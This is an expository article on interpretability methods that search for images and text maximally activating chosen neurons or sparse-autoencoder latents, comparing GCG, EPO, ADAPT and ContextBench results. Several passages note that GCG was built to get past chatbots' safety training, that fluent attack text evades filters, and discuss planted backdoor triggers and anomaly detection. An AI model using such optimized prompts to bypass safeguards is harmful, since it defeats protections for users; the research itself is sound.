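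Increasing ε₁ relative to ε₂ gives activation more weight but makes the images somewhat less realistic. A prior learned from typical data penalizes images of rare subjects as well as unrealistic ones. A weak prior such as smoothness avoids much of this problem, because a photograph of an unusual object is about as smooth as one of a common object.

### Several inputs for one unit

A single constructed image can be misleading when a unit responds to several things. Olah and colleagues describe a unit whose image showed eyes and downward curves, which suggested it detected the tops of dogs' heads. When they constructed several images together and rewarded differences between them, some had no eyes and one had upward curves. The unit turned out to respond mostly to fur texture, and one photograph that activated it showed a spoon with a similar texture and colour.

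Starting from different random images often isn't enough, because the searches tend to converge on similar results. Olah and colleagues therefore added a diversity term to the objective. For each constructed image, they computed a table G, called a Gram matrix, from one layer of the network:

Gᵢⱼ = Σ (response of channel i) × (response of channel j),

where a channel is one filter's responses across the image and the sum runs over all positions. The table records which filters respond together but not where. The diversity term is

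C = −Σₐ Σ_(b≠a) cos(Gₐ, G_b),

where a and b label the images and each table counts as one long vector. C is higher when the images activate different combinations of filters, so maximizing it along with the unit's activation pushes them apart.

With this term, optimizing for one unit produced images of several kinds of ball, and optimizing for another produced images of cats, foxes and cars. The term can also add irrelevant details, such as stray eyes, or make the images differ in unnatural ways. For example, someone might want separate images of footballs and golf balls, but the term doesn't favour that division.

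Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018) argue that the full set of images that strongly activate a unit reveals more about it than the single best image. They found that earlier methods, which relied on different starting points or random sampling, underestimated the variety of these images even for fairly low-level units. A search that misses this variety can also miss rare uses of a unit. If a unit responds strongly to cats and slightly less strongly to a rare object, plain ascent may activate the unit but return only images of cats.

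### Vision transformers and sparse autoencoders

Before MACO, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, adapted feature visualization to vision transformers. They maximized one entry of a layer's activations, summed over all patches, while penalizing total variation and applying random shifts, colour changes and noise to the image. They tested the method on 38 models.

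Ghiasi and colleagues' results depended on which part of the network they targeted. In their main model, the feed-forward layers expand each patch's 768 numbers to 3,072, and maximizing entries there produced recognizable images. Maximizing entries in the attention layers' keys, queries and values, which have only 768 numbers each, produced noise-like patterns. Ghiasi and colleagues suggest that the narrower layers pack many concepts into few dimensions. Such packing, called superposition, would make a single entry a poor target however well the search constrains the image.

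Zhu and Cangelosi applied the same Fourier-based method to three convolutional networks and a vision transformer, including intermediate layers. The images for the transformer were more diffuse, with less distinct objects. Zhu and Cangelosi attribute this to the transformer's reliance on attention across the whole image, but the high-frequency problem that Fel and colleagues identified may also contribute, because the method lets the Fourier magnitudes vary.

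*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts an image until its activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of reference photographs, rather than maximizing the target's activation. The photographs either show the target class or strongly activate the target unit. The method sorts both sets of activation values and reduces the differences between values of the same rank. For units inside the network, it also weights each activation by its estimated relevance to the target, so that an image made for a beak detector doesn't include the grass behind a bird.

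One test of whether the images were recognizable used CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text. For a large vision transformer, CLIP identified the intended class in 68.2% of VITAL's images and 3.9% of MACO's, compared with 64.8% of real photographs. In a study, 58 participants also rated VITAL's images as better matches for class names and reference photographs.

The size of MACO's deficit may depend partly on the setup. Görgün and colleagues report that a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, correctly classified only 29.4% of the MACO images constructed for it. Fel and colleagues constructed MACO images for a related network at a different image size, and six other classifiers recognized 82% to 97% of them.

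VITAL is a poor fit for rarely used mechanisms because it needs photographs that already activate the target. If a dataset contains none, VITAL will reproduce the statistics of the photographs that come closest to activating the target. Activation maximization produces less readable images but doesn't need such photographs.

Other recent work also uses gradient ascent but optimizes different targets. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses MACO to maximize the summed activation of a group of units that contribute to a prediction. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) targets sparse autoencoder latents in a convolutional network that processes images of patients' neurons. The gradient passes through the autoencoder and the network to a synthetic 128×128 image, while the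 weights of both stay fixed.

*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) targets latents in diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. It adds fresh noise to the constructed image at every step of the search, in the amount normally present at the chosen stage of denoising. It generates the starting image by adding the latent's direction to the model's activations, so the latent is probably already active when the search begins. For a rare latent, this could avoid the zero-gradient problem without requiring a natural example.

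Targeting latents helps with superposition, but it limits the search to what the dictionary contains, and a dictionary trained on typical data may have no latent for a rare mechanism. Researchers can still target the network's own units and directions, but they have to know which ones to choose.

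## Searching for text that activates a chosen feature

Gradient ascent works on images because a pixel can become slightly brighter, but a token in a text prompt can only be replaced with another token. A language model converts each token into an embedding, a list of continuous numbers learned during training. Gradient ascent can adjust these numbers as it adjusts pixels, but the resulting embedding usually doesn't match any token, so it can't be typed as text.

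Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, compared constructed inputs with real tokens for 924 neurons of BERT, an early language model from Google. For each neuron, they ran gradient ascent on a one-token input that could take any continuous value, then tried every token in the vocabulary. The constructed inputs activated the neurons at 42.5 on average, while the best real tokens reached only 1.28. The constructed vectors were about 1.3 times as long as the real ones, too little to explain the difference in activation, but they mostly pointed in different directions from the real ones. The cosine similarity between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. "Sofa" has a similarity of 0.67 to "couch" and 0.15 to "unit", and the average constructed vector had a similarity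 of 0.124 to its nearest token.

For 99.7% of the neurons, rounding the constructed vector to the nearest token did not produce the token that activated the neuron most.

Baeumel and colleagues conclude that words explain a neuron poorly because they capture only about 3% of its potential activation. But BERT receives only real tokens, so activations that no text can produce don't affect its behaviour. The 3% figure may also be too low, because they tested only single tokens and a phrase might activate a neuron more strongly. Looking for rarely used mechanisms requires searching over tokens for the highest activation that text can produce.

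Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, tried a compromise. They gave each position a probability for every word in the vocabulary, fed the model the corresponding weighted average of embeddings, and used gradient ascent to adjust the probabilities. On its own, this can settle on a blend, such as 60% "dog" and 40% "cat", which is still not a word. They therefore used the Gumbel-softmax,

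p = softmax((log q + noise)/τ),

where q is the original list of probabilities and τ is a temperature that falls during the search. Ignoring the noise, τ = 0.1 turns 60% and 40% into 98% and 2%, so the blend gradually becomes a single word.

On a small model trained on image captions, five-word phrases constructed this way activated neurons more strongly than the best phrases from a corpus. For a neuron that helped predict the word "race", the corpus search returned a phrase about horses, with an activation of 9.45. The constructed phrase mentioned both horses and motorbikes and reached 13.32, revealing a second use of the neuron. The technique did not work on BERT in later attempts, and most later methods search over tokens directly.

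### Swapping one token at a time

A discrete search can replace one token at a time and use the gradient to predict which replacements will help. Suppose e is the embedding of the current token, e′ is the embedding of a candidate, and g is the gradient of the target (the quantity to raise) with respect to the embedding at that position. The predicted change is

g · (e′ − e).

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the current token is at (0, 0) and the target is 2x − y + 3xy, whose gradient there is (2, −1).

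| Candidate | Predicted change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 − 1 = 1 | 4 |
| (1, −1) | 2 + 1 = 3 | 0 |
| (−1, 0) | −2 + 0 = −2 | −2 |

The predicted increase is larger for (1, −1) than for (1, 1), but (1, −1) leaves the target unchanged, while (1, 1) raises it by 4. The gradient misses the term 3xy because that term is flat at (0, 0), but the term matters for a swap, which is a large step. The method therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist prompts, then runs the model on each one to measure the actual effect.

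A 12-token prompt and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allow about 600,000 single-token swaps. Testing them all would take that many runs of the model, but one forward pass and one backward pass are enough to predict the effect of every swap. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao et al., 2017) used this shortcut to fool text classifiers, mostly by changing single characters.

In *AutoPrompt*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) used token swapping to analyse models. They searched for a few tokens that, when added to every input, would make a language model perform a task without any change to its weights. For example, adding "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" to sentences from film reviews let RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, classify 91.4% of them correctly as positive or negative, compared with 85.2% for a handwritten prompt. Shin and colleagues point out that prompting gives a lower bound on what a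 model knows. Similarly, failing to find text that activates a latent doesn't prove that no such text exists.

Later interpretability work mostly builds on Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a 2023 method for getting past chatbots' safety training. At each step, GCG picks a position at random, samples replacements from the tokens predicted to work best there, runs the model on each resulting prompt and keeps the best one. To apply it to a sparse autoencoder, researchers replace the attack's target with a latent's activation. As with images, the search should use the value before the ReLU.

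### Evolutionary prompt optimization

GCG usually produces gibberish, because nothing in its target favours readable text. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, added a penalty for improbable text. Their method, evolutionary prompt optimization (EPO), maximizes

L(t) = f(t) − λC(t),

where f(t) is the activation on prompt t and C(t) is the prompt's cross-entropy, meaning a language model's average loss per token. Lower cross-entropy means more fluent text, and λ sets how much fluency counts.

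Two prompts found for one neuron show the effect of λ, where a prompt's score is its activation minus λ times its cross-entropy. "Use this to program to a specific frequency, so for example" has an activation of 7.34 and a cross-entropy of 3.48, while "Longlowball in percent apart used number (so for example" has 10.13 and 7.68. The gibberish prompt scores higher at λ = 0.1 (9.36 against 6.99), but the readable one scores higher at λ = 1 (3.86 against 2.45). They tie at about λ = 0.66.

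No single λ suits every neuron, so EPO searches with several at once:

1. Start with eight random prompts, each assigned a different λ between 0.1 and 10.
2. For each prompt, use the gradient of its own objective to find the 512 most promising tokens at every position.
3. Make 32 copies of each prompt, each with one token swapped for a token on the shortlist.
4. Run the model on all 256 copies. For each λ, keep the copy that scores highest, even if the same copy wins for several values.

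Thompson and colleagues repeated steps 2 to 4 for 300 rounds, which took about 200 seconds on one GPU. Every 30 rounds, they kept only one prompt and rebuilt the population from it, to help the search escape dead ends. The output is a set of prompts along a Pareto frontier, meaning that for each prompt in the set, no other prompt found both activates the feature more strongly and is more fluent.

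"Fluent dreaming for language models" studies one neuron of Pythia-12B in detail. The neuron responds to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e.", and EPO found that it responds even more strongly to combinations of them, such as "i.e. for example". It also responds to the misspelling "exmaple", which, according to the paper, would take a scan of a large dataset to find. But these are rare inputs for a commonly used mechanism, so they don't show that EPO can find a mechanism that typical data doesn't activate.

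The search was also unreliable. Sixty runs on this neuron, differing only in their random starts, ended with maximum activations between 2.4 and 10.2. Unrelated text could produce activations below about 5, so a run that ended in that range could mislead researchers about what the neuron detects.

Thompson and colleagues attribute some failures to swapping only one token at a time. When a word consists of two tokens, replacing either one alone can make the text less fluent without raising the activation, even if replacing both would improve fluency and activation together. Larger changes, such as turning an English recipe into a Welsh one, also take more than one swap, and the half-translated versions are less probable than either the English or the Welsh one.

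### Beam search and ADAPT

Beam search builds a prompt from left to right without using gradients. It keeps a fixed number of partial prompts, called the beam, extends each with several tokens to which the model assigns high probability, and keeps the extended prompts that activate the target most. One forward pass gives both the activation and the next-token predictions, so each step takes little compute. A beam of 128 prompts with 32 extensions each gives 4,096 candidates per step.

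In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) describe a weakness of searches that only add tokens to the end of the text. They measure a latent's activation at the last token. If a latent fires only on "foo", the search tends to produce "foo foo foo", even though different earlier words might raise the activation further. Beam search can't revise those words once it has chosen them.

ADAPT, published in February 2026, uses beam search to find good starting points and token swapping to improve them. It runs three separate beams and can also insert tokens in the middle of a prompt. It then refines up to ten prompts over 25 rounds. In each round, it chooses with equal probability between gradient-guided swaps and swaps that use tokens to which the model assigns high probability. The prompts stay grouped by beam, and each group keeps its two best prompts even if another group is doing better.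 This prevents the search from narrowing to small variations on one early success. ADAPT fills the remaining places with the prompts that have improved most, and it increases a penalty for disfluent text as the search proceeds.

Cardoso and colleagues tested ADAPT on 486 latents from Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. The latents came from public sparse autoencoders, 81 from each of six layers, trained on the residual stream, the running total of activations that each layer reads and adds to. For each latent, they compared the constructed prompt with the passages known to activate it most in a large dataset. The activation ratio is the prompt's activation divided by that of the top passage, so a value above 1 means that the prompt activated the latent more strongly than any passage in the dataset. They also ranked the prompt against the top 15 passages, from 1 (best) to 16 (worst).

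The share of latents on which each method reached a higher activation than another was as follows.

| Method | Against GCG | Against beam search | Against EPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 70.4% | 84.0% | 78.6% |
| GCG | – | 56.4% | 63.2% |
| Beam search | 43.6% | – | 50.2% |

GCG did better than beam search in early layers and slightly worse in the last ones, and the two often failed on different latents, which helps explain why combining them worked. ADAPT's average activation ratio was at least as high as every other method's in all six layers.

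The comparison may be unfair to EPO. Cardoso and colleagues ran it for 50 rounds instead of the 300 used in the original work, so its poor result is evidence about short searches. They also compared it with the best of six independent GCG runs, though they acknowledge that EPO's single population tends to converge on variations of one prompt, which makes it more like a single run.

### How well the gradient predicts good swaps

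Since token swapping depends on the gradient's predictions, Cardoso and colleagues checked those predictions on 50 of the latents. They retraced earlier GCG searches and, at each step, tested 64 swaps sampled from the 1,024 tokens the gradient ranked highest and 64 sampled from the model's own predictions of likely tokens.

Swaps that the gradient ranked near the top of the shortlist were barely more likely to help than those near the bottom. The largest improvements did come disproportionately from the top, so the gradient was sometimes useful for finding an exceptionally good token. It was also informative across the whole vocabulary, because among tokens sampled at random, those with better predictions helped more often.

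Some of the useful tokens that the model suggested ranked near the very bottom by gradient, and most of these were punctuation and formatting. A search that uses only the gradient would almost never try them, which is a good reason for ADAPT to draw half of its swaps from another source.

Random choices during the search also affected the results. On 50 latents chosen to be harder than average, Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG three times from each of two starting prompts. The best and worst runs from the same start differed by a median of 0.20 times the dataset maximum. Starting from text written by a language model beat starting from random tokens in 62% of cases. Researchers therefore need to repeat the search from varied starts before treating a low activation as even weak evidence that a latent is hard to activate.

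ADAPT can also search for text that activates two latents at once. Simply adding their activations, a and b, would allow the search to maximize one and ignore the other, so Cardoso and colleagues used

(a^0.1 + b^0.1)^10.

This equals 8 if one activation is 8 and the other is 0, but 4,096 if both are 4, although the sum is the same. Given one latent for Marvel films and another for magnets, the search produced a prompt containing "Stark magnet", a reference to the character Tony Stark.

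Typical data often lacks this sort of input, a rare combination of fairly common subjects. A similar search could combine latents for Welsh, recipes and chess without requiring a single latent for all three. The demonstration was only brief, however, and some pairs did not work. Two latents that each respond to a different single token can't both respond strongly at the same position.

### Rewriting and infilling

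*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) introduces two versions of EPO that address the limits of single swaps in a different way. Both occasionally have another language model rewrite much of the prompt, then return to gradient-guided swaps.

EPO-Assist gives the current prompts, ranked by activation, to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. GPT-4o looks for what the top-ranked ones have in common and writes new, more natural prompts for EPO to refine. Graham and colleagues did this every 50 rounds.

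EPO-Inpainting uses LLaDA, a diffusion language model. LLaDA learns to restore tokens hidden anywhere in a passage using the text on both sides, whereas ordinary language models predict the next token from the text before it. Every 15 rounds, EPO-Inpainting freezes the quarter of the tokens that activate the target most, along with a random quarter of the others, and LLaDA replaces the rest. In a 36-token prompt, this keeps the nine most activating tokens and about seven others, and LLaDA replaces the remaining 20. If the frozen tokens made Welsh likely, this could turn an English recipe into a Welsh one in a single step.

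Of the benchmark's 715 tasks, 205 ask for text that activates a given latent, 500 ask for changes to a story, and ten use models with planted triggers. The latents come from Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Graham and colleagues counted only prompts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, roughly the range of human writing. Researchers disagree about whether fluency limits help a search. Activations are again relative to the highest in a dataset, but Graham and colleagues used the highest activation anywhere in the prompt, not only at the last token.

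The published win rates appear to cover about half of the latents. They nearly match the win rates in an appendix that covers only the 102 Gemma latents and gives 95% confidence intervals.

| Comparison | Share of latents won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| EPO-Inpainting over EPO | 60.0% | 50.5–69.6% |
| EPO-Assist over EPO | 57.0% | 47.4–66.3% |
| EPO-Inpainting over EPO-Assist | 56.0% | 46.0–65.7% |
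| EPO over dataset passages | 95.9% | 91.8–99.0% |
| GPT-4o alone over dataset passages | 17.3% | 9.1–26.3% |

The evidence that infilling helps is borderline, and the advantage of rewriting could be due to chance. Gradient-based search much more clearly outperformed GPT-4o alone. GPT-4o did poorly even though Graham and colleagues showed it the top dataset passages and an automatically written description of each latent. One latent had a misleading description and responded mostly to the number "1", which the EPO methods revealed and GPT-4o missed. For another, the dataset passages suggested that it responded to recent celebrities, but constructed prompts that named famous people from the past activated it more strongly.

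The size of the advantage over the dataset is less certain. EPO's prompts had an average activation ratio of 3.1, and EPO-Inpainting's averaged 3.8. But one dataset passage had a ratio of 35, although by definition none should exceed 1. For some latents, the recorded maximum must be too low or come from a different measurement, which would inflate the ratios for constructed prompts as well. The win rates are more trustworthy because they don't depend on the recorded maximum.

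ContextBench and ADAPT also seem to contradict each other about EPO. EPO beat GCG on 92.4% of latents in ContextBench, while GCG beat EPO on 63.2% in ADAPT. Most of GCG's prompts in ContextBench fell outside the permitted range of fluency, whereas ADAPT compared activations regardless of fluency. ContextBench also allowed longer prompts and three times as many rounds. Neither ranking is likely to hold under the other study's rules.

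### Changing a story

ContextBench's story tasks target the model's next word instead of a latent. The method may rewrite one sentence in each story to make a given word more likely at the end. In one story, Max checks the weather forecast, packs extra water and sets off along a steep trail. The natural ending is "he was triumphant", and the task is to make "injured" more likely. EPO's rewrite had Max choose unsuitable gear.

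GPT-4o alone beat EPO on 87.5% of stories and EPO-Assist on 83.3%. Graham and colleagues gave it the desired word, whereas the GPT-4o in EPO-Assist had to infer the aim from EPO's prompts. EPO-Assist still beat plain EPO on 68.8% of stories. A capable language model has little need for gradients when it is given the goal and can guess what text would achieve it. When a latent has no accurate description, the gradient supplies the missing information.

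The searches also sometimes raised the target score in ways the researcher did not intend. In a sample of 20 stories, EPO inserted the desired word itself in eight, and EPO-Assist did so in two. When the task was to make readers expect that a healthcare plan was "rash", EPO produced text about shingles, which raised the probability of the word in its medical sense.

### Rarely active latents

Neither study shows that rarely active latents are harder to activate, and neither tested very rare latents. Cardoso and colleagues sampled latents at low, medium and high frequencies, but they don't report results for each level. They suggest that if a latent fires rarely and on a single token, text that activates it could be very hard to find.

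Graham and colleagues give results by frequency for the 102 Gemma latents. Constructed prompts reached the highest activation ratios on latents of medium frequency, but frequency mattered less than the variety of words a latent responds to. The low-frequency group had 27 latents, divided into nine types. The best method's average ratio for each type ranged from 1.7 to 5.5, so the search appears to have beaten the dataset on less common latents too.

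"Low" here means active on fewer than one token in 1,000, and Graham and colleagues excluded latents active on fewer than one in 100,000. The Welsh recipe unit, at one input in a billion, would be about 10,000 times rarer than that cutoff. The ratio also favours rare latents. A dataset contains fewer examples of a rare latent's activity, so the highest activation among them is likely to be further below what the latent can reach, and a constructed prompt can exceed it more easily.

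A latent's frequency may also be a poor guide to how hard it is to activate. A single token swap can activate a latent that responds to one obscure word, and the gradient scores that word along with every other token in the vocabulary. But if a latent is rare because it requires several unrelated conditions at once, the search may have to change many tokens before the activation rises at all. The two latents could have the same frequency in a dataset, so a useful test would have to vary the number of conditions as well as the frequency.

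## How far constructed inputs stray from natural ones

A constructed prompt that activates a latent more strongly than any passage in a dataset could be something people occasionally write or something nobody would ever write. Researchers call the second kind off-distribution, meaning unlike typical data, but the term covers four different properties. An input can be improbable under a statistical model of the data, look wrong to a person, push activations outside their natural range, or combine features that never occur together. These properties often occur together, but an input can have some without the others.

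### Four meanings of "off-distribution"

The usual measure of improbability is cross-entropy. Thompson and colleagues found that 12-token passages from the Pile had a mean cross-entropy of 3.7 nats and a standard deviation of 1.1. They therefore treat a prompt of that length as natural if its cross-entropy is below 6, about two standard deviations above the mean. Cross-entropy depends on which model is used to compute it. A model trained mostly on English may assign a high cross-entropy to a recipe in Welsh that a Welsh reader would find ordinary.

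A text can have low cross-entropy and still be unnatural. If a passage repeats one word a hundred times, the repetitions soon become easy to predict, and the average loss falls below that of ordinary writing. Graham and colleagues therefore set a lower limit of 3 as well as an upper limit of 9. Even a text within those limits can contain an obvious mistake. One prompt that Thompson and colleagues constructed ends in "email-address Exsample" and has a cross-entropy of 3.89, close to the average for real text.

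Asking people is the direct way to measure whether a text looks wrong to them. Graham and colleagues had five people rate 80 rewritten story sentences from 0 (incoherent) to 5 (perfectly natural). The rank correlation between the average ratings and negative cross-entropy was 0.94, where 1 would mean that both ranked the sentences identically. This is good evidence that cross-entropy tracks fluency in story sentences, but the sample contained no prompts constructed for latents. The ratings also covered the whole scale, so the high correlation doesn't show that cross-entropy can tell slightly odd sentences from natural ones.

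For activations, the natural range has to come from running the model on ordinary text. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) tests several ways to detect inputs that a model processes unusually. One is the Mahalanobis distance d, given by

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ),

where x is the list of activations, μ is their mean on trusted data, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each activation varies and which ones vary together. Suppose two activations have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The point (1, 1) is at a distance of 1.0 from the mean, while (1, −1) is at a distance of 4.5, although neither number is unusual on its own.

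Ordinary text also produces some extreme activations. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) studies "massive activations", which are huge values in a few channels on a small number of tokens. They are part of how language models normally work, so a simple limit on size would flag natural text. A learned model of activations could be more flexible. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) trains a diffusion model on activations, mainly to keep them realistic when researchers edit them, but it might also detect unrealistic activations caused by a constructed prompt.

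Repetitive text is an extreme case by this measure too. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes neurons that add very large values to the activations of the first token in a text. After many repetitions of a word, the first attention layer can no longer distinguish the repeated token from a first token, so the same neurons increase the repeated tokens' activations to about the size of the first token's. That size is normal only at the start of a text, so the natural range depends on position.

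Fluent text can also shift activations. *Same Question, Different Words* (2025) compared the activations that paraphrases of the same question produced halfway through Meta's open model Llama-2-13b-chat. On average, activations for the paraphrase on which the model performed worst were further from those for the original question than paraphrases' activations typically were from one another. Earlier work had found that such paraphrases are hard to detect from the probability of their wording.

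New combinations of features are the hardest to measure. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* counts the sparse autoencoder latents that are active on a test input but never on the trusted data, which misses unfamiliar combinations of familiar latents. Counting unseen pairs of latents could catch such combinations, but new ordinary text probably contains many unseen pairs too. The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet has 34 million latents, which form about 580 trillion pairs. Fewer than 300 latents are active on an average token, so ten million tokens contain at most about 0.1% of those pairs.

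A missing pair of latents is informative only if the pair would be expected to appear by chance. Two latents that are each active on one token in 1,000 would coincide about ten times in ten million tokens if they were independent. If they never coincide, something probably prevents it. For two latents that are each active on one token in a million, the expected number is 0.00001, so never seeing them together is almost no evidence that anything prevents it.

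An unusual combination of words can still have an ordinary cross-entropy. Thompson and colleagues constructed a prompt ending in "(ie example, if", which has a cross-entropy of 3.81 and strongly activates the neuron for phrases such as "for example". Writers normally use "i.e." or "example", but rarely together. Such combinations matter because a network in superposition may confuse features that never appeared together in training.

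### How far searches move activations

The activation ratio roughly measures how far a search has pushed its target. The highest ratio for prompts within Graham and colleagues' fluency limits was 27.5, although errors in the recorded dataset maxima may have inflated it. Even an accurate ratio needs to be considered alongside the number of natural examples it is based on.

Suppose that, whenever a latent is active, its activation exceeds a with probability e^(−a/s), for some scale s. The highest activation among n examples is then about s ln n, and an activation r times that high should occur about once in n^r examples. For a latent with 100,000 natural examples, a ratio of r = 3 corresponds to one example in 10¹⁵, which is more than the number of tokens in any known training set. For a latent with only ten examples, the same ratio corresponds to one in 1,000, which a larger dataset might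 well contain. Real activations may not follow this distribution, but a high ratio is still weaker evidence that an input is unnatural when the latent is rarer.

In 2024, Thompson and colleagues also tested random directions rather than features. They chose 50 directions at each of seven layers of Pythia-12B and searched for prompts whose activations extended as far as possible along them. Without a fluency limit, EPO beat the best prompts found in 100 million tokens of the Pile. When they considered only constructed prompts with a cross-entropy below 6, the Pile did slightly better, so EPO exceeded the natural range for these directions only by using improbable text. By contrast, at a cross-entropy of 4, constructed prompts activated the "for example" neuron 1 to 1.5 units more than dataset passages did.

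Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, compared each natural prompt with one constructed using GCG to make the model continue in much the same way. They tested 17 open models with up to 3 billion parameters and a small model trained on children's stories. For a sentence about Tom playing in the grass, the search returned a string beginning "Bee Squeak Dickie paw".

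The constructed prompts contained rarer tokens than the natural ones and had a more even mix of tokens. On a scale where 1 means every token is equally common, the constructed prompts for Pythia-1.4B scored 0.93, compared with 0.80 for the natural ones. Melamed and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on a few of the activations at each prompt's last token, and these distinguished constructed prompts from natural ones with high accuracy. The same method did little better than chance at distinguishing natural prompts from randomly generated ones, so incoherent text alone doesn't seem to explain the result.

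The classifiers used only the last token, and in the published examples the constructed prompts mostly end in different punctuation from the natural ones. Some of the difference may come from that token rather than from how the model processed the whole prompt. The constructed prompts also matched the originals' behaviour only loosely. Melamed and colleagues kept prompts with a KL divergence of up to 10 nats, so the original's continuations could be about 22,000 times less probable after the constructed prompt.

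They also read the model's provisional next-token predictions at every layer. In instruction-tuned models, the predictions for the two prompts were similar in the early layers, diverged in the middle layers and converged again in the last few. Comparing only the outputs would miss that divergence.

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) matched outputs more closely by comparing two planted triggers with a suffix constructed by GCG on 16 examples where all three produced responses of similar meaning. The two triggers caused activation changes that were more similar to each other than to those caused by the suffix, especially in the middle and later layers. The sample is small, and the suffix was optimized to produce harmful responses rather than to imitate a trigger, but this is a clear case of similar outputs with different activations. Determining whether different mechanisms produced those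 outputs would require interventions on the network.

### When the natural trigger is itself improbable

A penalty on improbable text may remove the inputs that the search is meant to find, because the natural triggers of a rarely used mechanism are also improbable. A realistic prior on images may do the same.

This is less serious for longer prompts. The probability of a text that meets some condition is the probability of the condition multiplied by the probability of the text given the condition. If the text is otherwise ordinary, a one-in-a-billion condition therefore adds ln(10⁹), or 20.7 nats, to its total loss. Cross-entropy averages this increase over all the tokens.

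| What the text must contain | Added to total loss (nats) | Added to cross-entropy, 12 tokens | 36 tokens | 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A one-in-1,000 condition | 6.9 | 0.58 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| A one-in-a-billion condition | 20.7 | 1.73 | 0.58 | 0.04 |
| A given string of 20 random letters and digits | 82.5 | 6.88 | 2.29 | 0.16 |

A 12-token prompt that met the one-in-a-billion condition would have a cross-entropy of about 5.4, under the limit of 6. A prompt of the same length containing the random string would have at least 6.9, which is too high. In a 512-token passage, the string would barely affect the average. Longer prompts can therefore include rare triggers more easily without exceeding the limit, but they can also include short stretches of gibberish.

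A penalty applied during the search can do more harm than a limit applied at the end. In EPO, at λ = 10, the extra 1.73 nats would subtract 17 units from the score, which is more than the highest activation that Thompson and colleagues found for the "for example" neuron.

It would help to distinguish rare inputs from those that never occur. A language model gives every text some probability, so "never" has to mean too improbable to expect in the model's lifetime. If a model processes a trillion inputs, a one-in-a-billion condition should arise about 1,000 times, while one with probability 10⁻²⁰ almost certainly won't arise.

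This comparison should use the combined probability of all the texts that activate the mechanism, which is much harder to estimate than the probability of a single text. An individual text can be ordinary and still have a tiny probability. For example, a 12-token passage with the Pile's average cross-entropy has a total loss of 44 nats, or a probability of about 5 × 10⁻²⁰.

A more practical test is whether similar natural text also activates the target. Researchers can identify the tokens that the activation depends on, rewrite the rest of the constructed prompt as fluent text, and check whether the target still responds. The misspelling "exmaple" passes easily because people make that mistake. If only one exact string of gibberish works, the response may be an accident of the weights that no natural input would cause.

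An unnatural input may also be a planted trigger. A string of twenty random characters is unlike any natural text, but anyone who knows it can type it at any time. When someone chooses an input deliberately, its probability in typical data doesn't predict how often the model will receive it.

### Whether to require fluency

Graham and colleagues argue that fluent inputs are more likely to occur in deployment, harder to detect, more revealing of the underlying mechanisms and more likely to represent general patterns. Cardoso and colleagues doubt that inputs need to be fluent when the goal is to activate a particular latent. In their view, the demand for fluency comes from research on bypassing chatbots' safety training, where readable text can get past filters. Such attacks can also produce the same output through several mechanisms, whereas a search for inputs that activate a latent specifies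 the internal target directly.

They tested whether a fluency penalty at least helps the search avoid dead ends. On 50 latents weighted towards difficult ones, they ran GCG with λ set to 0.3, 1, 3 and 9. Stronger penalties lowered the activations.

They also tested whether a penalty makes the results easier to interpret. Three raters, one of them an author, scored prompts for 60 latents from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matches the dataset examples). The raters agreed reasonably well (Krippendorff's α = 0.65, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Adding a penalty of λ = 1 to GCG made no significant difference to the ratings. For plain GCG, prompts with higher activation ratios tended to get higher ratings (a correlation of 0.645), and most prompts that exceeded the dataset maximum (a ratio above 1) were interpretable.

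The results are stronger evidence against heavy penalties early in the search than against fluency itself. ADAPT, which penalizes disfluent text mostly in later rounds, received the highest ratings. A fixed λ of 1 may also have been a weak penalty for many of these latents. The difficult latents came from the last three layers tested, where activations tend to be much larger, so the same penalty influences the search less.

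The rating scale is also a poor fit for rare mechanisms. It measures whether people can recognize a known pattern, not whether the text is natural. A prompt that shows the pattern in an unfamiliar form can score at most 4. When the aim is to find something the dataset lacks, a prompt unlike the dataset examples may be the most valuable result.

Much of the disagreement comes from different aims. Researchers looking for text that could cause harmful behaviour in deployment have good reason to favour text that users might write, but those who want to know what a latent detects can learn it from gibberish if the pattern is visible. It is still unclear whether fluent inputs reveal more about mechanisms. Graham and colleagues assume that they do, while Cardoso and colleagues found no benefit in a small test of one penalty.

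The limits of 3 and 9 also exclude a lot of natural text. For the Gemma latents, about 21% of the dataset passages and 57% of GPT-4o's prompts fell outside them. GPT-4o writes fluently, so most of its rejected prompts were probably too predictable rather than too strange.

The limits can change which method performs better. On the story tasks, Graham and colleagues replaced GPT-4o in EPO-Assist with the smaller GPT-4o-mini. The average improvement in the target score fell from 2.18 to 1.71, but average cross-entropy fell from 8.46 to 5.38, so more of the rewrites met the limits. Among those that did, the GPT-4o-mini version won 60% of the time.

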